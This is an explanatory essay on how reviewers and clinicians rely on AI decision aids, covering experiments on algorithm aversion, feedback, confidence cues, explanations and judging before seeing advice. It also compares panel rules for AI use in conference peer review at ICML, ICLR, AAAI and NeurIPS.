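A trial in university admissions gave reviewers a suggested score, which none of these conference trials did. During the pandemic, a highly selective American university stopped requiring standardised test scores while applications rose. It introduced a model that used each applicant's record and other application data to predict their chance of admission. Admissions officers saw this prediction next to each file, as a score from 1 to 10. The university meant the score to help them decide where to direct their attention, and no score led to automatic admission or rejection.

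Showing officers a falsely low score for some applicants would test whether the score influences them, but it would be unethical. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* They built two models in the same way, but trained one on a single year of past applications and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall, yet they gave different scores to 73.2 percent of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 admissions round, a random draw determined which model's score the officers saw. No applicant's score came from a model known to be worse, but when the two scores differed, chance determined whether officers saw the higher or the lower one.

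Displaying the higher score instead of the lower one made very little difference to admission. Among the 14,305 applicants about whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4 percent of those with the higher score on display and 4.0 percent of those with the lower one. Lee and colleagues estimate the effect at 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect did not grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened. It was also close to zero among applicants to whom at least one model had given a 9 or a 10, who had the best chance of admission.

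The experiment is good evidence that officers did not defer to the score, but it does not rule out a modest influence that could matter to a single applicant. The 95 percent interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. When only 4 percent get in, an extra 1.1 points would improve an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. The two scores were also only one step apart in 45 percent of the disagreements.

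### Sound discretion or disuse

Lee and colleagues attribute the result to professional discretion, with officers treating the score as one consideration among many. Officers were probably right not to follow it closely. The models were trained on the university's past decisions, so the score predicted what the admissions office would decide, which is of little use to an officer who has read the whole file. Officers could also read recommendation letters, which the models never saw. An equally good model would often have given a different score, so officers who followed whichever score they were shown would have treated similar applicants differently for no reason.

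In the experiment, the university admitted a larger share of applicants at each higher score, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the scores were meaningful inputs to the decisions. The conclusion does not follow, because both models predicted admission well, so applicants with high scores would have been admitted more often even if the officers had never looked at the scores.

If officers did ignore the score, whether this was a mistake depends on whether they overlooked strong applicants, which the university wanted the tool to prevent. An officer who reads every file with care may lose nothing by ignoring the score, but one who skims the last fifty files might overlook a strong applicant whom the tool had scored 9. Admissions offices, like grant panels, have no agreed right answers against which to count such mistakes.

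Other trials suggest that a score alone often has little influence on experienced professionals. Lee and colleagues cite one in which giving judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. But in Kentucky, judges became much more lenient when the state added a recommendation to the risk level they already had. An admissions officer who sees only a score of 7 has no recommendation to follow and doesn't have to explain disagreeing with the score.

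The university could find out which account is right by hiding the score for some randomly chosen files. Lee and colleagues varied which score the officers saw but always showed one, so their study had no unaided decisions for comparison. If officers opened high-scoring files sooner than similar files with hidden scores, or spent longer on them, the tool would be working as intended even though it rarely changed a verdict. If officers treated both groups the same, the university would know that they were not using the score.

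## Ways to calibrate one reviewer's trust

If an institution wants reviewers to stop ignoring a useful tool, it should aim for them to rely on it more where it is right and less where it is wrong. A measure that makes Brandt follow every recommendation more readily increases the good agreements in the appropriate-reliance table but reduces the good overrides. It may still improve accuracy if the tool is more accurate than Brandt, but it doesn't calibrate Brandt's trust.

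In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of case with 223 dermatologists, who had 15 years' experience on average. The dermatologists classified 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, and could change each answer after seeing an AI's advice. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10 percent. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer in 82 of 569 cases, or 14 percent. They gained a net 57 right answers out of about 5,350, which improved their accuracy by only 1 percentage point. If they had always adopted the AI's answer, they would have gained 1,384 right answers and lost 569.

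On another measure, the dermatologists relied slightly more on correct advice than on incorrect advice (d = 0.1). But they used the AI too little and could hardly tell when to use it. Most of the remedies researchers have tested address only underuse.

### A little control over the forecast

The best-known remedy is to let people change the algorithm's output. In the first experiment of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to predict how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants learned that a statistical model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, then chose to use either its forecasts or their own for all 20 students. Only 32 percent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it, and when they could replace 10 of the 20, 73 percent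 did.

The amount of control hardly mattered. In a second experiment, with 816 online workers, 47 percent chose a model they could not change, compared with 71 percent when they could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, 71 percent when the limit was 5 and 68 percent when it was 2. The effect also occurs with human forecasts. In a further experiment, permission to make small changes raised the share of people who chose another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 percent, and the share who chose an algorithm's from 46 to 69 percent.

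To find out how much the changes reduced accuracy, the researchers had 818 people make ten forecasts by an assigned method, learn their average error, and pick a method for ten more. Their errors in the second round were as follows.

| Method chosen | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model, with changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model, with unlimited changes | 20.25 |
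| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

Small changes therefore made the forecasts no worse by any measurable amount, but unlimited changes made them about two percentiles worse. People chose these methods themselves, so differences in skill could explain part of the gaps. But in the first round, when the researchers assigned the methods at random, people who could change the forecasts freely also did significantly worse than people who had to accept them.

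None of this helped participants tell good forecasts from bad ones. Their errors fell because the model was much more accurate than they were, so almost any movement towards it helped. A limit on changes could stop a reviewer from making a large change that is justified. Suppose Brandt knows that an applicant's key collaborator has left, and the tool suggests 80 for a project that now deserves 50. With a ten-point limit, Brandt can only reduce the score to 70. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments may improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks.

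Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested whether people would accept a model more readily if they could see how it worked. Their 280 online participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. About half saw charts of how each factor changed the model's forecast. Among participants who had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own, 63.9 percent of those with the charts chose the model, compared with 60.2 percent of those without, which is not a reliable difference. Letting participants change each forecast by up to 50 bicycles raised the share who chose the model from 51.1 to 73.9 percent.

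Participants missed by 128 bicycles on average when they could not change the model's forecasts, by 110 when they could make limited changes and by 100 when they could make any change. The last two figures do not differ significantly, and they do not support the idea that a limit improves accuracy. One likely reason the unlimited group had the smallest average error is that everyone in it saw the model's forecasts, while people in the other groups who rejected the model worked without them. The charts may have helped a little, since participants who saw them missed by 109 bicycles and the others by 116. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed almost 1,300 people to detect an effect that small reliably.

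*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting in which people used the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55.

Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further research on telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and on presenting the task as more objective. These changes might make Brandt less averse to the funder's software, but they wouldn't help Brandt spot a bad recommendation. Reducing average aversion is an improvement only if people had been trusting the algorithm too little.

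### Feedback and practice cases

To know when to trust a tool, a reviewer needs to see how its recommendations turned out. With outcome feedback, Brandt makes a decision and then learns the true answer and whether the tool had it right. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes three ways this feedback can fail: people may not change their opinion of the AI, may change it too little, or may change it but behave as before. Lower trust also doesn't always lead people to reject advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of clinicians, mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

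If feedback does not change opinions, *The Belief Update Gate* suggests trying cumulative summaries of performance. A running total would remind Brandt of the tool's successes, which are easier to forget than its visible errors. It might read "right on 31 of your last 40 files, against 27 for your own first judgment".

Experienced professionals can overlook evidence that plainly contradicts an AI. In one experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly told physicians that some patients were highly sensitive to a treatment. The physicians then treated patients and saw who recovered. The treatment worked equally well for everyone, but the physicians gave it more often to the supposedly sensitive patients and judged it more effective for them. They made the same mistake in a second experiment, where the treatment had no effect on anyone. Earlier research had found the same mistake among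 the general public and traced it to people ignoring part of the evidence when they judge cause and effect. A summary that compares treated and untreated patients side by side might therefore work better than showing one outcome at a time.

Reviewers can also learn to trust a tool too much if it makes no mistakes in the practice cases. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

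| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment compared each group's results on right and wrong suggestions, so it does not isolate the effect of the flawless start. A flawless start may have little effect if it is very short. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The first three figures were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the others, and this made no clear difference to how they handled the next seven. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers did not help either.

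The workers' attitudes mattered more. Those who had said a week earlier that they were sceptical of AI rejected more correct figures than the enthusiasts did, but they caught so many more errors that they were more accurate overall. Training that made them enthusiasts would probably have made their work worse.

### Where the tool is weak

A reviewer can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which recommendations to doubt. Suppose three quarters of applications are in biology, where the tool is right 90 percent of the time, and the rest are in history, where it is right 50 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 80 percent. Without the tool, Brandt is right 70 percent of the time in both fields. If Brandt knows only the overall figure and always follows the tool, 80 percent of the decisions are right. If Brandt knows the figure for each field and follows the tool only in biology, 85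 percent are right.

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites research from 2003 which found that information about a system's limits and typical errors helped people avoid both over-reliance and disuse.

Warnings are most useful for errors that reviewers would otherwise miss. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers corrected 82 percent of mistyped figures, such as ones with two digits swapped, and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to spot. Brandt will probably notice a wrong sample size without help, but may need a warning that the tool often misjudges whether a statistical method suits the question.

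A tool can also state a confidence level for each recommendation. Under the earlier rule for overrides, Brandt's evidence justifies an override only if it is at least κ ÷ (1 − κ) times as common among the tool's wrong recommendations as among its right ones. That threshold is 1.5 at 60 percent confidence and 19 at 95 percent. The conference gossip in the earlier example had a ratio of 2, so it could justify overriding a recommendation marked "60 percent" but not one marked "95 percent". This works only if the stated figures are accurate, so that about 60 percent of the recommendations marked "60 percent" are right.

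Clinical evidence is mixed on whether it helps for an AI tool to state its uncertainty. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, lists certainty signals among the features that influenced whether clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. *The Belief Update Gate*, however, cites research in which confidence cues did not consistently improve reliance. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5 percent of the time when the tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0 percent when it did not. They tended to feel more confident with the tool whether or not it was right. The tool's designers now plan to show its certainty next to each suggestion but have not yet tested whether this helps.

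### Explanations

Reviewers could also judge a recommendation by the reasons the tool gives for it. This may not calibrate their trust, because a language model can write a persuasive case for a wrong score. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that 3 of the 11 studies that dealt with calibration found over-reliance or similar biases, particularly when explanations seemed highly reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

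Explanations do not always have this effect. The same review describes an experiment that varied whether the advice given to clinicians was correct. Explanations improved the clinicians' overall ability to accept good advice and reject bad advice. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of people reading radiology reports, found that explanations helped even when the AI was wrong. Some readers who would have made a mistake on their own saw the AI's faulty reasoning and moved to the right answer.

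Many studies measure only whether explanations increase trust, which is a poor test of their value because a clear explanation does harm if it raises trust in a wrong recommendation. A systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarised in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, found that clear and clinically relevant explanations can raise clinicians' trust, while confusing ones can lower it or leave it unchanged.

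The results may conflict because people can check some explanations but not others. Brandt can quickly check a statement that the budget on page 12 leaves out staff costs, and will trust the tool a little less if it is false. Praise for a "robust methodology" gives Brandt nothing to check. Explanations are still a less dependable remedy than a better tool. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of four commonly studied factors, found that the AI's correctness and clinicians' prior attitudes to it had more consistent effects than explanations or expertise.

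### Judging before seeing the advice

An institution can change the order of work, rather than add information, by having a reviewer record a judgment before the tool's recommendation appears. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with trainee teachers in China. Each trainee chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios, such as one about a pupil who rarely speaks in class but takes notes and finishes the work. Half of the AI's recommendations were deliberately misleading. An answer counted as correct if both choices matched those of an expert panel.

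| | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Correct when the advice was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |

This comes closer to calibration than most of the other remedies, because reliance on wrong advice fell sharply while reliance on right advice fell by only one point. The one-point drop is not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a larger one.

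A funder's tool should be wrong much less than half the time, so protection against wrong advice would be less valuable. If the rates in the table held, judging first would produce more correct answers as long as the tool was right less than about 94 percent of the time. At that accuracy, the 16.2-point gain on the few wrong recommendations would just offset the one-point loss on the many right ones. If the true loss were five points, the threshold would be about 76 percent.

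With a very good tool, seeing the advice first may be better than forming an opinion first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of medical diagnosis, clinicians scored 75 percent without AI, 82 percent when they consulted it after forming their own opinion, and 85 percent when they saw its opinion first. The difference between the last two was not significant overall, but those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87 percent, so clinicians who deferred to it usually gained.

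Judging first also removes most of the time saving, because Brandt has to finish the work before opening the tool. But it gives the funder the record of unaided judgments it needs to measure reliance on the tool.

### Advice only where it helps

A tool can also withhold advice where the reviewer already knows better. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this idea with 1,083 online participants, who each made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All the engineers were good hires, so participants needed no help with them. Of the other applicants, 60 percent of those in sales and 40 percent of those in communications were good hires.

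| Design of the recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 69.5% |
| Most accurate recommendation for all applicants | 76.2% |
| The same, but silent on types where participants could decide alone | 78.8% |
| Most accurate recommendation for non-engineers | 81.6% |
| Recommendation for non-engineers, with the same silences | 80.1% |

Participants who received the standard algorithm's recommendations did no better than the algorithm alone, which was right 76.0 percent of the time. It recommended hiring candidates of one personality type only because including the engineers changed the result. The redesigned version left engineers out of the calculation and recommended rejecting that type, which was better advice when participants were unsure. Participants could still use their own knowledge to hire the engineers. Withholding some recommendations also helped, but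 less than changing their content.

The researchers could design such good advice because they had invented the applicants and knew exactly what participants knew. A funder does not know which projects Brandt has heard about at conferences. It could start from a record of the files on which Brandt's overrides proved right, but for most grant applications nobody ever finds out whether an override was right.

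### Trust over months

Nearly all these experiments lasted one session, while a reviewer may use a tool for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance took account of how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. They divide the effect of a tool at any given time into two parts:

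overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect on a given day is the difference the tool would make to a reviewer who first received it that day. The habituation effect is the further difference made by having used it on all the earlier cases. In the following invented example, Adler and Brandt would each get 70 percent of decisions right without the tool, both now and in six months.

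| | Brandt | Adler |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on first use | 66% | 78% |
| Correct after six months' use | 76% | 68% |
| Immediate effect | −4 points | +8 points |
| Habituation effect | +10 points | −10 points |
| Overall effect after six months | +6 points | −2 points |

Anyone relying on a one-day experiment would recommend the tool for Adler but not for Brandt, and would be wrong about both. Brandt needed time to learn how to use it. When reviewers need this time, Wang and Baiocchi recommend a simpler design or realistic training before they use the tool on real cases. Adler's decline could mean that Adler has come to accept everything the tool recommends, or has grown tired of it and ignores even its good advice. The appropriate-reliance table would show which. For either problem, Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular refresher training or offering advice on fewer cases.

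They also define a skilling effect, which compares a reviewer who has just lost the tool with one who never had it. If Adler would now make 65 percent of decisions correctly without help, the tool has lowered Adler's skill by five points.

To measure all these effects, an institution could randomly choose when each reviewer gets and loses the tool, and keep some reviewers always aided and others always unaided. Switching the tool on and off from file to file is simpler, but reviewers carry habits from one file to the next, so the result mixes early and late effects. This may be a weakness of the paper-by-paper experiment that NeurIPS designed for 2026, though a smaller one if each reviewer has only a few papers. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout. If a funder replaces its language model twice a year, its reviewers may have learned the weaknesses of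 a model it no longer uses.

### A training exercise with 40 past cases

A funder could build an exercise from 40 completed projects it supported, after outside experts have judged which ones succeeded. For each project, Brandt reads the original application, predicts success or failure, sees the tool's prediction, answers again and then learns the outcome. The tool should make mistakes about as often as it does in real use, so that Brandt does not learn to expect perfection. It must also have no access to the outcomes, which could be in a language model's training data if the projects' results were published.

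Suppose the results are as follows, and Brandt never changes an answer that the tool agrees with.

| First answers | Files | Brandt right at first | Brandt switches | Brandt right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Only the tool right | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Only Brandt right | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 26 | 6 | 28 |

On 40 files, Brandt was right 26 times without the tool and 28 times with it, and the tool was right 30 times. That is too few files to show that the tool helps Brandt or that Brandt should follow it more often. Brandt's improvement comes from six switches, four from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. If good and bad switches were equally likely, at least four of the six would still be good about a third of the time.

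Only the 16 disagreements can show whether the tool is better than Brandt. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6 about 45 percent of the time. The split would have to be at least 13 to 3 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the tool really wins 10 of every 16 disagreements, the funder would need about 300 files for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

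The exercise gives even less evidence about whether Brandt can tell good advice from bad. Brandt switched in 40 percent of the disagreements where the tool was right and 33 percent of those where it was wrong. The 95 percent intervals run from 17 to 69 percent and from 10 to 70 percent, so Brandt might be an excellent judge of the tool's advice or a very poor one. The exercise can still reveal extreme behaviour. If Brandt had never switched in 16 disagreements, Brandt's true switching rate would probably be below about 20 percent.

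Brandt may learn more from individual files than from the totals. Brandt can reread the six files on which the tool was right and Brandt refused to switch, and look for a common reason. The tool's mistakes may also form a pattern. Suppose that 5 of its 10 errors fall among the 8 applications from one small research field. If the field made no difference, five or more errors would fall there only about 1.5 percent of the time. But a funder that checked ten separate groupings like this would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of finding such a pattern in at least one by luck. The funder should test the pattern on new files before telling Brandt to distrust the tool in that field.

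Brandt's second answers may also improve because Brandt has thought about each file twice. The funder can check this by asking Brandt for a second answer on some extra files without showing the tool's prediction. Giving the same exercise to 20 reviewers would teach the funder much more about how its reviewers respond to advice, but nothing more about the tool's accuracy, because the tool would still have been right on the same 30 files out of 40. Since the funder supported all 40 projects, the exercise cannot show how well Brandt or the tool would recognise a good application that the funder turned down.

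## Rules that keep a panel consistent

Training can improve each reviewer's judgment of a tool, but one reviewer may still use it on an application that another would have read without it. To keep that difference from deciding an applicant's result, a funder needs a rule for the whole panel. It could ban AI assistance, require it or leave the choice to reviewers. It could also match reviewers willing to use AI with applicants who consent, or add a separate, clearly labelled AI review to every file.

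| Arrangement | Score gap | Dissenting reviewers | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Disappears if everyone obeys, otherwise persists unseen | Keen users lose help or break the rule | Get human judgment without an AI error check |
| Required use of one tool | Disappears if everyone really uses it | Refusers comply, pretend to or leave | Share the tool's errors |
| Free choice | Persists | Nobody has to give way | Depend on which reviewer they get |
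| Sorting by consent | Persists between the two groups | Most work under a rule they accept | Decide whether to allow AI |
| Labelled AI review for every case | Small if reviewers otherwise work unaided | Can ignore the AI review but not remove it | All get the same extra review |

Conferences already have very different rules on using language models in reviewing. Kim and colleagues compared policies from 2025 and 2026 and found that the computer-vision conferences CVPR and ECCV banned language models. CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, allowed them only for help with language. ACL Rolling Review, which serves language-technology conferences, allowed both language help and tools that help check proofs. ICLR did not prohibit any particular use but required reviewers to disclose how they used the models.

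### Bans and secret users

By the earlier formula, the noise from uneven use is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of reviewers who use AI. In the ICML survey, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban had used a language model anyway, so *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.17. Under the permissive policy, the share was 91.5 percent, so it is about 0.08. For the same score gap, the ban would leave more than twice as much of this noise as the permissive policy.

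The gap need not be the same, since someone already breaking a rule might delegate more of the work, and ICML's trial found little sign of a gap in any case. Secrecy is a bigger problem for a funder, because it cannot measure or correct for the effect of reviewers who break a ban without saying so.

Bans may also drive some reviewers away. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), the organisers of ICML 2026, surveyed past reviewers for *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*. About 40 percent of respondents said that losing AI help with writing would hamper them and might lead them to stop reviewing.

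### Requiring everyone to use the tool

If every reviewer used the same tool, the gap would close, but a rule that only required them to use AI could create new gaps, because tools differ greatly in severity. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four language models review 200 articles already published in leading journals. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5 percent of the articles and another for all of them. When Hamroun planted a flaw in each article, the share of flaws each model detected ranged from 17.0 to 60.5 percent. A funder would therefore have to specify the tool, the version and the instructions.

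Giving reviewers different tools would not make their errors independent either. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes*, tested panels of up to eight language models on 1,404 conference papers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers, and eight models together scored papers only about as well as three people. Mueller tried six remedies, including a wider mix of models, and none restored independent judgment while also improving the scores. Models can differ in overall harshness and still misjudge the same papers, so a panel whose reviewers use different chatbots could have both score gaps and shared errors.

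Brandt can also easily satisfy a requirement to use the tool by opening it and then scoring the application as before. Reviewers who refuse on principle may resign instead, and losing its most conscientious members could make a panel less accurate.

A milder rule would have reviewers submit their own score, then read the tool's comments and say whether anything changed. This would suit reviewers who want to judge independently, but it would save little time.

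### Free choice with disclosure

Letting reviewers choose avoids these conflicts but does not reduce the gap. About half of the ICML reviewers surveyed had used a language model, and *p*(1 − *p*) is highest when exactly half of reviewers use one.

Disclosure lets an institution see who used AI. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* also requires reviewers who use AI to write or edit any part of a review to submit the assessment they first wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. Senior chairs may read this material, but authors do not see it. If the original assessment includes a score, the chairs can calculate how much each reviewer changed their score after consulting AI, which conferences usually cannot do.

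The policy relies on reviewers writing the original honestly and before they open a chatbot. ICLR also invites them to skip the AI and submit the original, so the extra paperwork may discourage AI use as well as reveal it. Disclosure rules do not prevent heavy use. ICLR already required disclosure in 2026, when AI wrote about a fifth of its reviews and, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), more than half showed signs of AI use. These figures do not show how many of the reviewers disclosed using AI.

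### Sorting by consent

ICML chose two policies for 2026 because its organisers expected any single rule to alienate a large part of the field. Some senior researchers had told them a complete ban was unrealistic, while others had warned that reviewers who delegate their work to AI write worse reviews and lose authors' trust.

In November 2025 the organisers surveyed 1,100 people who had reviewed for that year's conference, and 150 replied. The survey offered a permissive policy and a stricter one that still allowed some AI use, and several respondents asked why a complete ban was not an option. The organisers therefore surveyed 500 other reviewers with a ban as one of the choices, and 74 replied. Of these, about 40 percent strongly preferred the ban as reviewers and about 30 percent strongly preferred the permissive policy. About half would require the ban for their own papers.

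These were rough estimates. With 74 replies, sampling error alone puts the 40 percent between about 29 and 51. Also, 85 percent of the people contacted did not answer, and those with strong objections may have been more likely to reply. When authors made the real choice, they required the ban for only 29 percent of papers, well below the half that the survey suggested. But the survey was right that many people wanted each rule, which mattered most for the design.

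The surveys also shaped the permissive policy. About 70 percent of respondents said they were likely to use AI to polish their writing, so the organisers allowed it, although this ruled out some ways of detecting violations. They prohibited AI summaries because they wanted people to assess the papers.

ICML then gave each reviewer one policy for all their papers. Papers whose authors required the ban went only to reviewers working under it, while other papers could go to any reviewer. Authors who required the ban also had to accept it as reviewers, which secured enough people to review those papers. Area chairs could not see which policy a reviewer or a paper had, so they could not discount a review because the reviewer was allowed to use AI.

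Sorting respects people's wishes, but a large score gap makes consent a tactical choice. In the earlier example of a three-member panel, aided reviewers score an application one point higher. If half of the reviewers available to consenting applicants use the tool, the application has about a 52 percent chance of passing with its author's consent and a 19 percent chance without it. Applicants who disliked AI would feel pressure to accept it. ICML's policies barely affected scores, but a funder whose tool suggests scores should measure the gap before it asks applicants for consent.

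The funder could instead rank the two groups separately and support the same share of each. That would remove the tactical advantage, but it would be unfair if one group had better projects.

### Rules that are hard to enforce

Even under ICML's permissive policy, 155 of 425 survey respondents (36.5 percent) admitted at least one disallowed use of AI. About 24 percent had used it to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16 percent to draft an outline or part of the review, and 15 percent to identify strengths or weaknesses. The policy did not explicitly cover another common use, checking technical correctness, so a reviewer may not know whether asking a chatbot if a proof is sound counts as asking about a paper's weaknesses.

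ICML punished violations of the ban. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that they flagged 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. They deleted the reviews and dismissed 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged. They also rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the offenders. The organisers had looked for traces that AI can leave when a reviewer gives it a paper and copies the output, and a person verified every case. They estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false accusation.

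That certainty meant that most violators escaped. The 506 people were about 5 percent of the reviewers under the ban. The later survey excluded them and still found 22.5 percent using AI, so ICML caught roughly one violator in six.

Some respondents argued that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Only reviewers who follow the rules lose the time and help that AI offers. Stricter detection could make this worse. Kim and colleagues cite tests on 50,156 reviews in which detectors often mistook human-written reviews for AI-written ones when AI had only polished them. Wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest reviews could mean accusing hundreds of people at a conference of ICML's size. Rejecting an offender's papers also punishes co-authors who may have done nothing wrong.

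Others concluded the opposite, that only a complete ban was defensible, because they expected any permitted use to expand gradually until AI wrote whole reviews. Of 723 respondents who commented, 315 said imperfect compliance would not change which policy they preferred, 29 said it would, and the rest did not say.

The objection is persuasive against rules that depend on what a reviewer privately asked a chatbot. It is weaker against rules in general, because many reviewers obeyed ICML's ban when they could have broken it with little risk. A funder can also choose rules that its software enforces. If the software withholds the suggested score until Brandt submits one, nobody needs to check whether Brandt judged first. Brandt could still consult a private chatbot, but would have less reason to if the funder provided a good one.

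### One AI review for every case

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave one labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes how the system assessed qualities such as mathematical correctness and the strength of the experiments in separate stages, then criticised and revised its own draft. It finished all the reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

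With this arrangement, an author's access to AI criticism does not depend on which reviewers they get. Use can still be uneven, since some reviewers will study the AI review and others will skip it. Reviewers and chairs said in only 13.8 percent of their responses to AAAI's survey that the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Reviewers could still consult their own chatbots, so a conference also needs a rule about those.

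Reviewers like Brandt could write their reviews before reading the AI's. AAAI (2026) has a similar rule for its 2027 conference, where reviewers who join in the second round cannot see the first-round reviews until they have submitted their own.

AAAI's survey received 5,834 responses, each about a single review. Respondents rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was in identifying technical errors. Respondents also thought AI reviews overemphasised minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own. The AI reviews were useful to 53.9 percent of respondents and not useful to 20.2 percent.

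These preferences are weak evidence of review quality. Respondents volunteered, and they knew which reviews came from AI. Authors supplied 65 percent of the responses about human reviews but 29 percent of those about AI reviews, and the preference for AI was stronger among authors. A low score from a human reviewer could also get a paper rejected, whereas the AI reviews gave no scores, and some authors may have preferred the AI reviews for that reason.

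The AAAI team planted 783 errors in published papers. Its system found 64 percent of them, while a single prompt to the same kind of model found 43 percent. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) report that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. But Mueller found that even eight models together missed 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses human reviewers had raised. An AI review can be better than any one person's and still miss much of what a group of people would notice, which is a good reason to add it to human reviews rather than replace them with it.

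### A common tool with a log

An institution can also provide one approved tool, either optional or required, and record how reviewers use it. Several ICML respondents asked for this. NeurIPS built such a tool into its reviewing website for its 2026 experiment. Each participant reviews some papers without AI and others with one of two kinds of chatbot. Only reviewers and authors who consent take part. The conference logs everything the reviewer and the model write, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing whether the reviewer had a chatbot or which kind it was.

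NeurIPS had published no results by early December 2026. When they appear, they will not cover reviewers who refused to take part.

Logging reviewers' use of AI can change how they use it. In Almog's study, freelancers relied less on good AI advice when an evaluator could see how often they took it. NeurIPS replaces names with random strings, which should reduce this effect. A funder could do the same and let its auditors, but not its managers, read the records.

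### The freedom to disregard a tool

The law may limit an institution's power to require AI use. Under Article 14(4) of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stay aware of the danger of relying on it too much.

Article 26 covers the institutions that use such systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

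Neither article applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for uses such as education, employment and law enforcement to 2 December 2027. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes university admissions and the examination of asylum claims, but not the review of grant applications or conference papers.

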